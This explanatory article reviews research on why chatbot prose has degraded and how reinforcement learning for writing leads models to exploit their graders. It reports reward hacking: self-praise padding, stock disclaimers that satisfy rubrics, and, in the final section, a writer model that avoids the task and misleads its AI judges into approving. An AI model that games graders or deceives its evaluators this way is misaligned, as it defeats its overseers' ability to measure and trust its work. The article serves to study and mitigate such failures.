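| Related words far apart | the guitar sitting in the corner because you're still "deciding" teaches you | The reader has to remember "guitar" until "teaches" |
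| Rare word pairs | reader-patience budget | The reader can't predict the next word |

Clark and colleagues collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays. They tested five smaller models and nine large recent ones, including four Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6. For human comparisons they used film subtitles for the conversations, posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for the coding sessions, and 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students.

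All nine large models used more rare word pairs than the students did, and more often made things the subjects of verbs that normally need a living subject. In conversation, most of the models also strung more nouns together, put related words further apart and left out "that" more often than the film subtitles did.

The human comparisons are imperfect. Film characters tend to speak in short sentences, while the chatbots were explaining how to buy a house or choose a dog. A good adult essayist might also use more rare word pairs than a school student, and readers might like them.

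Clark and colleagues therefore also compared the models' sentences with paraphrases, which they made by having a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have expressed the same thing without it. Most features did become rarer, especially in conversation and coding. Translation programs favour common wording, so vivid human prose would probably lose some rare phrases too. But the text of the small Llama models changed much less, so translation doesn't explain the whole effect.

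The study measured the text but did not test how people read it. A reader may slow down at "this asymmetry bites" and still enjoy it, and may understand "calendar it" at once. Until someone times people reading these sentences or tests what they understood, we can only infer from experiments on other texts that the sentences are hard to read.

The results suggest that the problem arises after pretraining. Olmo 3, a small open model, comes in three versions, one with only pretraining, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. Rare word pairs became more common relative to the paraphrases with each successive version, and the reasoning version's excess was as large as that of the leading models.

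Clark and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code rewards correct answers without rewarding clear ones, while limited context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) favour brevity. They tested the effect of brevity on a small Qwen model, which had to turn lists of facts into correct English sentences. For a correct sentence, the reward was:

reward = 1 − λ × number of tokens

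The constant λ sets the penalty for each token. With λ = 0.1, an eight-token sentence containing "the book the professor wrote" gets a reward of 0.2, while the same sentence with "that" has nine tokens and gets 0.1. In a group of 16 sentences, half with "that" and half without, the shorter ones have an advantage of +0.05 and the longer ones −0.05. Each training step therefore makes the model a little more likely to leave out "that", even without an instruction to do so.

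A KL penalty limits this drift. At the theoretical optimum, one extra token divides a sentence's odds by e^(λ/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.04, the factor is about 12, so a model that started with an even split would leave out "that" 92% of the time. Without a KL penalty, only the end of training stops the drift. Models trained without the penalty left out an optional "that" more than 98% of the time at every length penalty the researchers tried.

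The models also left out "that" in phrases such as "sure that the door was locked", which weren't in the training data. But only one of four unrelated constructions became shorter, and only when training had no KL penalty. A length penalty can therefore change a model's grammar, but this experiment doesn't show that it can produce the whole style of a modern chatbot. We also don't know how strongly the developers of closed models penalise length.

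A length penalty should make a model drop small words and pack nouns together, while a grader that overrates ornament should make it add phrases. Clark and colleagues point out that training on human feedback has tended to make answers longer. Released models show both faults, so both causes may contribute.

Some features, such as giving a thing a verb that normally needs a person, could come from either cause. "This asymmetry bites" is a short way of saying that an asymmetry causes a problem. GPT-5's phrase about a whisper that embarrassed the chairs saves no words, but a grader that overrates metaphors might well reward it.

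Claude Opus 5.5 had lower values than Opus 5 on 19 of the study's 21 comparisons, and the difference was clear in eight. This result suggests that a developer can reverse at least part of the decline in writing without giving up on code. It fits Altman's account, in which OpenAI had put its effort elsewhere, better than Friedman's view that the decline is structural.

### Habits from private reasoning

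Many recent models write private notes before they answer. These notes only have to help the model reach the answer, and people sometimes find them very hard to follow. If the model learns a compressed style in the notes, it may start to use it in its answers.

Some evidence suggests that writing habits can spread between a model's reasoning and its answers. When Baldo and colleagues rewarded only the finished stories, the model's reasoning changed too. The results for Olmo 3 are also consistent with a style spreading from reasoning to answers. The models' prose also differed more from its paraphrases in long conversations and coding sessions than in single essays. In these longer sessions, a model has already processed a lot of text and may write as if the user remembered all of it.

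Such a leak is a plausible explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. Training for correct answers might instead change both the notes and the answers directly, and the versions of Olmo differ in more than whether they write notes.

### Readers who have seen it before

Readers may also have changed. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 2% of a model's answers. Someone who reads five answers a week will see it about once every ten weeks and will probably never notice it, while someone who reads 50 a day will see it about once a day. If the first person starts reading as much as the second, the model will seem to have got worse even if its answers haven't changed.

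Xu and colleagues think familiarity explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether machine stories are creative. A story may seem original to someone who has read few others by the same model and banal to someone who has read many. OpenAI similarly says its models' mentions of goblins were charming one at a time.

Familiarity explains why readers complain about the prose better than it explains why models write that way. It can't explain changes that a computer can count, such as the rise in mentions of goblins. Readers can also only tire of a phrase if a model keeps using it, and a grader that scores one text at a time can help create that habit before readers come to dislike it.

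Repetition is also fairly easy to reduce directly. Paech and colleagues wrote a program that detects overused phrases as a model writes. When one appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first word, makes that word less likely and has the model try again. They then trained Gemma to make the same choices without the program, for example by calling a princess "Nadia" or "Freya" instead of "Elara". The training removed about 90% of the overused phrases with almost no loss of quality, according to an AI judge. Gemma could evidently write without these phrases, though readers might eventually tire of the replacements too.

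### Telling the explanations apart

A developer could test most of these explanations separately by training several copies of one pretrained model. The developer would train one copy on a grader's scores for prose and the others only on mathematics and code, with and without a length penalty, and with and without private reasoning. The developer would then count how often each habit appears in the copies' stories and have people compare the stories without knowing which copy wrote them. These readers should include both people who use chatbots every day and people who hardly ever do.

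| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The grader overrates a habit | The habit grows in the copy trained on the grader's scores, and the grader likes it more than the people whose preferences it learned |
| Those people like the habit | The habit grows in the same copy, and they like it as much as the grader does, but expert readers don't |
| Training favours short, correct answers | The habit grows in the copies trained only on mathematics and code, and grows faster with a length penalty |
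| Private reasoning affects the answers | Among copies trained on the same problems, the habit grows much more in those that write notes first |
| Readers are tired of the habit | Daily users dislike it much more than newcomers, and newcomers come to dislike it after reading many stories |

Several rows could be true of the same model, and different habits could have different causes. Only the developers can run the experiment on models as large as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.5. Outside researchers could start with Olmo 3, whose versions are public, by having people read its answers and testing what they understood. That would show whether the features Clark and colleagues counted make the text harder for people to read.

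## Changing the reward so that it is harder to exploit

A developer who can't remove a grader's errors can still change the reward so that the model gains less by exploiting them. Baldo and colleagues did this with penalties that change, while Chakrabarty and colleagues used editors' corrections to improve the grader. Most other fixes change how the grader's verdicts are converted into rewards. Researchers have tested several of these on creative writing, and others only in medicine and science.

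### Comparing texts within a group

Jia and colleagues trained Writing-Zero with their pairwise grader, which needs a second text for comparison. They didn't have a good reference text for every prompt, so they used the writer model's own output. The model writes a group of texts for a prompt, and the training program picks one at random as the reference. The grader then compares each of the other texts with it. The advantage is +1 for a text that beats the reference and −1 for one that doesn't.

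Suppose the grader ranks the four lighthouse stories, from best to worst, as A, B, C and D. If story B is the reference, A gets +1 while C and D get −1. If story C is the reference, A and B both get +1 and D gets −1. Training will make B more likely in some steps and less likely in others, but A will get +1 whenever another story is the reference.

The reference always comes from the current model, so the standard rises as the writing improves. Jia and colleagues considered keeping the best text from an earlier round, but the model's writing would have surpassed it. A random reference can be unusually good or bad, so that nearly every text gets the same advantage and the model learns little. Jia and colleagues therefore discard a group of 16 texts if at least 13 get the same result against the reference.

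The fixed size of the reward may also reduce how much a model gains from hacking. An ordinary reward model might score a text with a long passage of self-praise far above the rest, which would push the model being trained strongly towards writing such texts. With a fixed reward, that text receives no more than one that barely beats the reference. The drawback is that a great improvement also receives no more than a tiny one.

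Jia and colleagues compared Writing-Zero with the same base model trained on an ordinary reward model's scores. The texts from the ordinary run had a mean length of 1,872, of which 417 was appended explanation of how well the text met the request. Writing-Zero's texts averaged 1,292, of which 58 was explanation. Explanation made up 22% of the length in the ordinary run and under 5% with Writing-Zero.

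On test pairs of creative writing, Writing-Zero's grader was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary reward model. Yet Writing-Zero scored 3.84 on a separate reward model that Jia and colleagues had built for evaluation, while the run trained with the ordinary reward model scored 2.83. They report that the ordinary run's texts became largely unreadable, but it still scored higher than Writing-Zero on WritingBench, a public benchmark with an AI judge (8.87 compared with 8.29).

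The experiment changed both the grader and the training rule, so we can't tell which one helped. The human evaluation also covered only a related model, Writing-R1, which Jia and colleagues trained the same way from a model that could already follow instructions. Over 166 prompts, people preferred Writing-R1 to its starting model 47 times and the starting model 13 times, with 106 ties. Against a version trained on the ordinary reward model, Writing-R1 won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties, a lead that could easily be due to chance.

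The human evidence from fiction is better. *Rewarding Creativity* used the same kind of reference to train a model that continues stories from an outline. On 300 prompts, annotators preferred this model's stories 66.8% of the time and those of a model trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model 20.9% of the time.

Here, though, the pairwise grader was also far more accurate, agreeing with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of test pairs. The Bradley-Terry model agreed with them on 54.1%, which is barely better than guessing. The improvement may therefore come from the pairwise grader's accuracy rather than from resistance to hacking. A pairwise grader that overrates metaphors will still choose the story with more of them.

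### Adding a check on the prompt's requirements

Some failures are easy to check for, such as a story that exceeds its word limit. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined a reward model for writing quality with a language model that lists the prompt's stated requirements and checks the text against them. A text passes only if it meets every requirement.

The simplest way to combine the two results is to average them, but then a text with a high enough quality score can break a rule and still come out ahead. Liao and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from every text that breaks a rule, and they make it large enough to push all of these texts below the group's average. If k of the n texts break a rule, the smallest penalty that works is:

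penalty = (n × (highest score among the rule-breakers + margin) − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

The margin is how far the highest-scoring story that breaks a rule must fall below the new average. In the lighthouse example, the stories scored 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the prompt set a limit of 500 words, only story A exceeded it, and the margin is 0.5. The penalty is (4 × 2.5 − 4) / 3, or 2. Story A drops to 0 and the average drops to 0.5, so A's advantage changes from +1.0 to −0.5. Story B's advantage changes from 0 to +0.5, so training now strengthens B.

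Liao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-32B. WritingBench measured its writing, and IFEval measured how often it obeyed checkable instructions such as word counts.

| Reward | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Quality score alone | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Requirement check alone | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| Quality score with the penalty | 7.93 | 86.7% |

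When Liao and colleagues trained a model on the quality score alone, the average text grew to more than 1,400 tokens. In one of their examples, a doctor needs to reply to a patient's thank-you letter, and the reply must open with a particular sentence. This model wrote a warm reply but left the sentence out.

People then compared texts for 200 prompts. The model trained with the penalty won 45.5% of comparisons against the quality-only model and 33.5% against the model trained on the average. Ties were allowed, so a model can win less than half of its comparisons and still win more often than it loses. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, presumably from a different calculation.

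The penalty only covers requirements that the prompt states and the checker can verify. The reward model still ranks the texts that pass, so the writing model can keep adding metaphors as long as it stays within the word limit.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric can cover qualities that the prompt never mentions. Usually, each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A criterion can also describe a fault, and a text earns that weight by avoiding the fault.

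Suppose the rubric for the lighthouse story gives 4 points for an ending that follows from the opening, 3 for a keeper with a motive, 2 for vivid imagery and 1 for mentioning the sea. The muddled story A meets only the last two criteria and gets 0.3. The plain, well-plotted story D misses only the imagery and gets 0.8. This rubric would correct the original grader's mistake if the judge can recognise a good ending.

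*POLARIS* used a more elaborate rubric to train Qwen3.5-9B to write stories. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge during training, awarded up to 100 points for six kinds of strength, such as character depth and narrative arc. It could deduct up to 151 points for ten kinds of fault, such as weak dialogue and over-explanation. It could also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything not on these two lists.

The researchers added parts of this reward in response to earlier exploits. Models trained towards the strengths wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a deduction for overwrought language. Stories that were too short scored too well because they had fewer sentences to find faults in, so the researchers scaled their rewards down. This scaling alone halves the reward of a story that is a quarter of its target length. A simple program also subtracts points for repeated phrases and wrong lengths.

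Each training group contained five stories by the model and one human-written story from a published anthology. The judge scored all six, but only the model's stories counted towards the average. The human story's advantage was its lead over that average in standard deviations, multiplied by up to 0.4. For example, if the model's stories average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10 and the human story scores 0.70, the human story's advantage is at most 0.4 × 3, or 1.2. This gave the model a better story to learn from even when its own five were equally mediocre.

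GPT-5.4 judged the results with the same rubric. The original model scored 18.5, the trained model 52.1 and the human stories 68.7. A version trained without human stories in its groups scored 49.7, so most of the gain came from the rubric reward. The human stories mattered more for prompts that asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, where the model trained with them scored 44.1 and the one trained without them scored 37.7.

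Two annotators also rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. The trained model won 67.5% of its comparisons with the original, counting a tie as half a win, and 51.2% of those with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size. Gemini 3 Flash, comparing texts written for other prompts, rated the trained model 134 Elo points above Qwen3.5-27B, which corresponds to winning about 68% of the time. The difference in prompts may explain some of the gap between the annotators' results and Gemini's, but we would also expect a gap if the model had learned to exploit its training judge's preferences.

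Both annotators found some of the language too heavy and full of jargon, even though the reward included a deduction for overwrought prose. They also noticed contradictory details. In one story, a hacker describes a first date as if it were a network connection. An AI judge gave the story 15 out of 20 for coherence, but one annotator complained of "logical incoherence throughout the story".

The training run was also short. The model wrote about 6,400 stories, while Baldo and colleagues' model wrote roughly a hundred thousand in the run that filled its stories with the word "galactic". Scores were still rising at the end of the shorter run, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the rubric would hold up under longer training.

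### How models exploit rubrics

Longer training runs in medicine and science suggest that it might not. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions in both fields, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the answers but took no part in training.

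Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share of false credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The judges made similar kinds of mistakes. Each kind has an easy equivalent in fiction:

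| Mistake | Share of false credits | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36% | The rubric requires a reason to stay and a reason to leave, and the story gives only one |
| Assuming something that the text never states | 35% | The keeper lives alone, so the judge credits the story with telling us he is a widower |
| Accepting something that is only related | 29% | The rubric requires a storm, and the story mentions the sea |

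Better judging would reduce these mistakes, but it wouldn't fix a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 2.91 points less concise, 0.85 less accurate and 1.02 worse overall.

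The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including particular content. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes a criterion that requires an answer to recommend consulting a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy by adding the same disclaimer to every answer. Similarly, if a rubric for fiction gave points for a twist and for a character's backstory, a model could put both into every story, whether or not they belonged.

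Listing what an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The rubric in *POLARIS* is better balanced, since it can deduct more points than it awards, but its list of faults is still finite. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts. A developer could combine these repairs with changes to the training.

### Dropping criteria at random

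A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. For example, a model may always satisfy a criterion about good organisation by opening with a neat bulleted summary. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single criterion always counts. All the texts in a group are scored with the same shortened rubric so that their scores are comparable.

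Suppose story A leads its group by 4 points, all from one criterion, while story B leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both stories lead by 2 points on average. But A leads by 4 points half the time and has no lead the other half, while B leads by 1 to 3 points in 14 of the 16 possible combinations. The training signal in favour of B is therefore steadier. Yang and colleagues think this makes the model learn shortcuts more slowly, though they describe it as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

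They trained Qwen3-8B for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to questions from other datasets. The table gives Claude's scores as percentages.

| | No dropout | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best score | 67.5 | 69.8 |
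| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the late decline smaller but didn't prevent it. In science, the ordinary run fell 21.5 points from its best score by step 600, and the run with dropout fell 16.4. This makes sense, because a shortcut can still raise the reward on average even if it doesn't raise it at every step. By the end of the ordinary run, many answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

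In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse average than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good. Dropout is also less effective when criteria duplicate each other. If two criteria both reward vivid imagery and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping them together.

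The method adds almost no computation, since the judge makes no extra calls. But the experiments ran each setting only once, and no people judged the answers. A story's qualities may also depend on one another more than a medical answer's do. A training step that ignores whether the ending makes sense could reinforce a story that a reader would reject outright.

### Using several graders

A developer can also score each text with several graders, so that a text that exploits one of them gains less. Suppose three graders give story A scores of 2.0, 0.6 and 0.5, and story B scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0. Story A has the higher average, 1.03 against 0.97, because one grader gave it 2.0. If the developer uses each story's lowest score instead, story B ranks higher, with 0.9 against 0.5.

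In *Helping or Herding?* (2024), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that combining reward models in this way reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. One possible reason is that graders share some errors, which averaging doesn't remove. Suppose each grader's error has a shared part and an independent part, each with a variance of 1. Averaging ten graders cuts the variance of the independent part to 0.1 but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the total falls only from 2 to 1.1. Adding more graders can't bring it below 1, and the writer model can still exploit the error that remains.

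Later results also suggest that graders share many errors. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models made each kind of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Both models come from OpenAI, so graders from different companies might share fewer errors.

Asking one grader several times helps even less. The accuracy of Writing-Zero's grader rose from 57.5% to 59.2% with eight votes per pair instead of one. When Jia and colleagues gave a text +1 only if it beat the reference in two separate votes, the trained model's score rose from 3.84 to 3.86. Repeated votes reduce a grader's random variation, but they can't correct a preference that appears in every vote.

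### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls during training, the developer can stop training at the peak. In the medical runs by Yang and colleagues, this would have worked about as well as dropout. The ordinary run reached its best score, 31.2, near step 240. That was almost equal to the dropout run's best score and higher than the dropout run's later average.

It is hard to decide when to stop training, because the training judge's score doesn't help. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, that score peaked at or near the end, even in the two where the panel's score had peaked much earlier. A stronger judge can check saved copies of the model, but this costs money and the results depend on the kind of writing that judge scores highly.

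Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, had it write answers, and then measured how probable the model found the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average over tokens of (log probability without the rubric − log probability with it)

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40 / 0.50), or −0.22. As the model learns to do what the rubric describes without being told, the gap moves towards zero. When the gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning anything useful from the rubric. In each of the four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

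This signal can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, which would have given a developer watching it no reason to stop training. Yet when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model.

For fiction, the safest check is to have people compare writing from saved copies of the model, but doing this throughout a run would be very expensive. Suppose a developer saves 30 copies and has readers compare each one with the next. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 783 comparisons, so the 29 pairs would take nearly 23,000. Comparing a few copies from widely separated points in the run would be more practical.

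Stopping early also gives up whatever the model was still learning. A model might begin to overuse metaphors at step 100 while its plots continue to improve until step 300, so no single stopping point would give the better plots without the extra metaphors. In the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, even the best saved copy from the ordinary run scored lower on EQ-Bench than the best one from the run with changing penalties. If those scores can be trusted, changing the reward produced a better model than stopping the ordinary run early could have.

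### Limiting drift from the starting model

A KL penalty lets training continue but holds the model close to its old habits, good and bad.

The penalty restrains a common bad habit less than a rare good one. Suppose β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1, and two features each add 0.5 to a story's reward. One is an ornate opening, which the starting model already writes in 20% of its stories, and the other is a quiet, well-prepared ending, which it writes in one story out of 1,000. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of each feature by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The ornate opening then appears in about 97% of stories and the quiet ending in only about 13%.

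A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which can be a drawback for prose because the developer may want to change some of the starting model's habits. *POLARIS* switched the KL penalty off and relied on its other penalties to prevent degenerate text. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty may achieve little more than stopping the run early would.

The evidence for these repairs is uneven, and people have confirmed only some of the gains:

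| Repair | Fault it addresses | Strength of evidence | Who confirmed the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison within a group (Jia and colleagues; *Rewarding Creativity*) | Padding and self-praise | Moderate, because the grader changed along with the training rule | People, most clearly in *Rewarding Creativity* |
| Penalty for breaking stated requirements (Liao and colleagues) | High-scoring texts that ignore the prompt | Moderate, with better writing scores on four models | People, on 200 prompts |
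| Rubric with deductions, plus human stories in each group (*POLARIS*) | Purple prose, rewards for very short stories, and weak long stories | Moderate, from one short run | Two annotators, who compared the result with the original model but not with simpler training |
| Rubric dropout (Yang and colleagues) | Shortcuts that satisfy a few criteria | Moderate in medicine and science, untested on fiction | AI judges only |
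| Several graders (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Errors that the graders don't share | Moderate for a partial benefit, weak for prose | Only an AI grader in the Writing-Zero test of repeated votes |
| Early stopping (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Decline late in training | Good if the developer has a reliable signal, which is hard to get for fiction | AI judges only |
| Limit on drift (Gao and colleagues) | Gibberish and other large departures | Weak as a way to reach higher quality | AI graders only |
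| Changing penalties (Baldo and colleagues) | Bad habits that appear during training | Moderate, with one run of each kind | AI judges only |

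## Whether a stronger AI grader solves the problem

The repairs described so far leave the grader's errors in place and try to make them less costly. A developer might instead look for a grader that makes fewer errors. The hopeful argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Judging writing is easier than producing it, so a model can recognise better stories than it can write.
2. Graders improve as language models do.
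3. A grader's errors differ from the writer model's, so the grader won't reward the writer model's own faults.

If all three hold, a strong enough grader can train a model to write well, and the improved model can perhaps serve as the next grader.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Many people who can't write a good novel can recognise one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models, and compares one form of it to the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. It also notes that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own even when they can't match it.

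*Rubric Curriculum RL* tested the idea on fiction. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair of their own stories, and kept the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 served as the standard of quality. It rated the chosen stories above single attempts more than half the time, even when there were only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model.

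The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and they preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Training a model on its own judgements can therefore improve its writing without a stronger model.

The test for a gap is easy to pass, though, because the chosen stories only have to be better than average. By the earlier best-of-n calculation, even a judge whose scores have a 0.1 correlation with quality would pass. A judge can also pick the best of a small model's stories without being able to recognise an excellent one.

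Judging isn't always easier than writing, either. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows, while a judge still has to handle every borderline case. A prompt for a lighthouse story has countless passable answers, so writing one may be easier for a model than telling which of two is better. Excellent stories are much rarer, so it is more plausible that judging them is easier than writing them.

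A grader also needs a standard to judge against. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), research on the gap between generating and judging usually compares producing a solution with checking one against an existing standard. Writing the standard by listing everything that would be acceptable is itself a kind of generation. A model that forgets to give a character a motive when it writes a story may also forget to include motive in the rubric.

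### Do better models judge prose better?

Stronger AI graders do better on general tests of graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several graders on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public collection with known preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, compared with 66% for five small open models. The gap was smaller on 300 pairs from a collection about safety, at 71% to 65%, so a grader's strength on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

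The evidence on prose is less encouraging. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Autoresearch* that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol preferred machine-written sections of research papers to sections by human experts in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. Some of these choices may have been right, since an expert's section isn't always better. But the preference reversed when the models used rubrics aligned with expert writing, so they could evidently apply a different standard, though they didn't by default.

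For fiction, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared an AI judge with seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments. The researchers built the judge from Llama and Qwen models, choosing the versions that best matched human ratings of 97 older stories. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.65. The judge and the students then read 60 new pairs of stories. In each pair, one story was by a reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem before answering) and the other was by an older or simpler model.

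| Pairing | Students' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic effort, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5, high effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 19 of 20 |

The GPT rows are weaker evidence against the judge than they appear. If 60% of readers prefer GPT-5's story in every pair, a judge that always picks the majority's choice will pick GPT-5 every time. This doesn't explain the DeepSeek result, because the students leaned slightly the other way. The judge also gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (the correlation between sentence length and score was −0.70), so it may have been responding to the reasoning models' habit of writing short sentences.

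The students are an unreliable standard, since any two of them agreed on only 53.8% of judgements, barely more than chance. The judge also didn't include the strongest models of 2026, and no one seems to have tested those models directly against professional readers of fiction yet. Newer models aren't automatically safer, since Heilig's nonsense kept fooling successive versions of GPT even when they reasoned first.

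### Do graders and writer models make different mistakes?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a judge shares a wrong answer with another model, the judge marks it as correct, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself. Both studies used questions with right answers, but a similar problem is likely with prose. A judge that tends to write lines like "the tide forgot the name of its shore" is unlikely to mark them down in someone else's story.

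Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench had an average correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

A majority vote of the three judges was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one judge alone. If the judges had made their errors independently, it would have been right about 98% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found that nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, and that the best single judge beat the panel.

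Adding weaker judges makes a panel more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier judges, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strong judges from different companies.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. The researchers had seven versions of two small model families write 1,389 very short stories, and measured the models' preferences between stories. Training after pretraining made the models' own writing more predictable, but barely changed how much they favoured predictable writing as judges. A model can therefore have a habit as a writer without favouring it as a judge. We don't know whether this holds for much larger models.

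A writer model can exploit a grader's faults without sharing them, so even a grader with entirely different faults wouldn't be safe.

### A stronger judge in training

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested what happens when a writer model trains against more capable judges. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard, much as Gao and colleagues had used a large reward model in place of human readers. Liu and Yu's team had gpt-oss-120b score about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on these scores.

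Some judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, initially by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then by reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gpt-oss-120b's score)² / 81

A judge that was 3 points off received 0.89, and one that was 9 points off received 0. A score in an invalid format received −1.

The researchers then trained three writer models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps. They regularly had gpt-oss-120b score the models' answers to 1,000 new requests. The table shows how closely several judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b before this training (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) and how the writer models' scores from gpt-oss-120b changed.

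| Judge used in training | Agreement | Scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell in a similar way |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Fell in a similar way |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

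All the judges without reasoning eventually failed. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but the writer models still learned to exploit them. A KL penalty didn't prevent this.

When writer models were trained with judges that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the Llama model trained with the 4B judge, they found that the model consistently avoided the task and misled the judge into approving the result. gpt-oss-120b still gave the outputs high scores after they rewrote its instructions several times to target this behaviour.

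The same Llama model did nearly as well with a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. The 8B model scored higher than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (72.5%), even though its outputs didn't attempt the task. The other two writer models scored lower on this benchmark than the Llama model.

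Having a reasoning judge compare texts in pairs didn't help. A Llama model trained this way reached 90.8% on the same section, again by misleading GPT-4.1.

The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on the test set did not predict how well they would train writer models. The two 4B judges' agreement figures differed by less than a point, yet gpt-oss-120b scored one judge's writer models poorly and the other's highly. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than either 4B judge and still failed. By late in training, the writer models' answers probably no longer resembled those in the test set.

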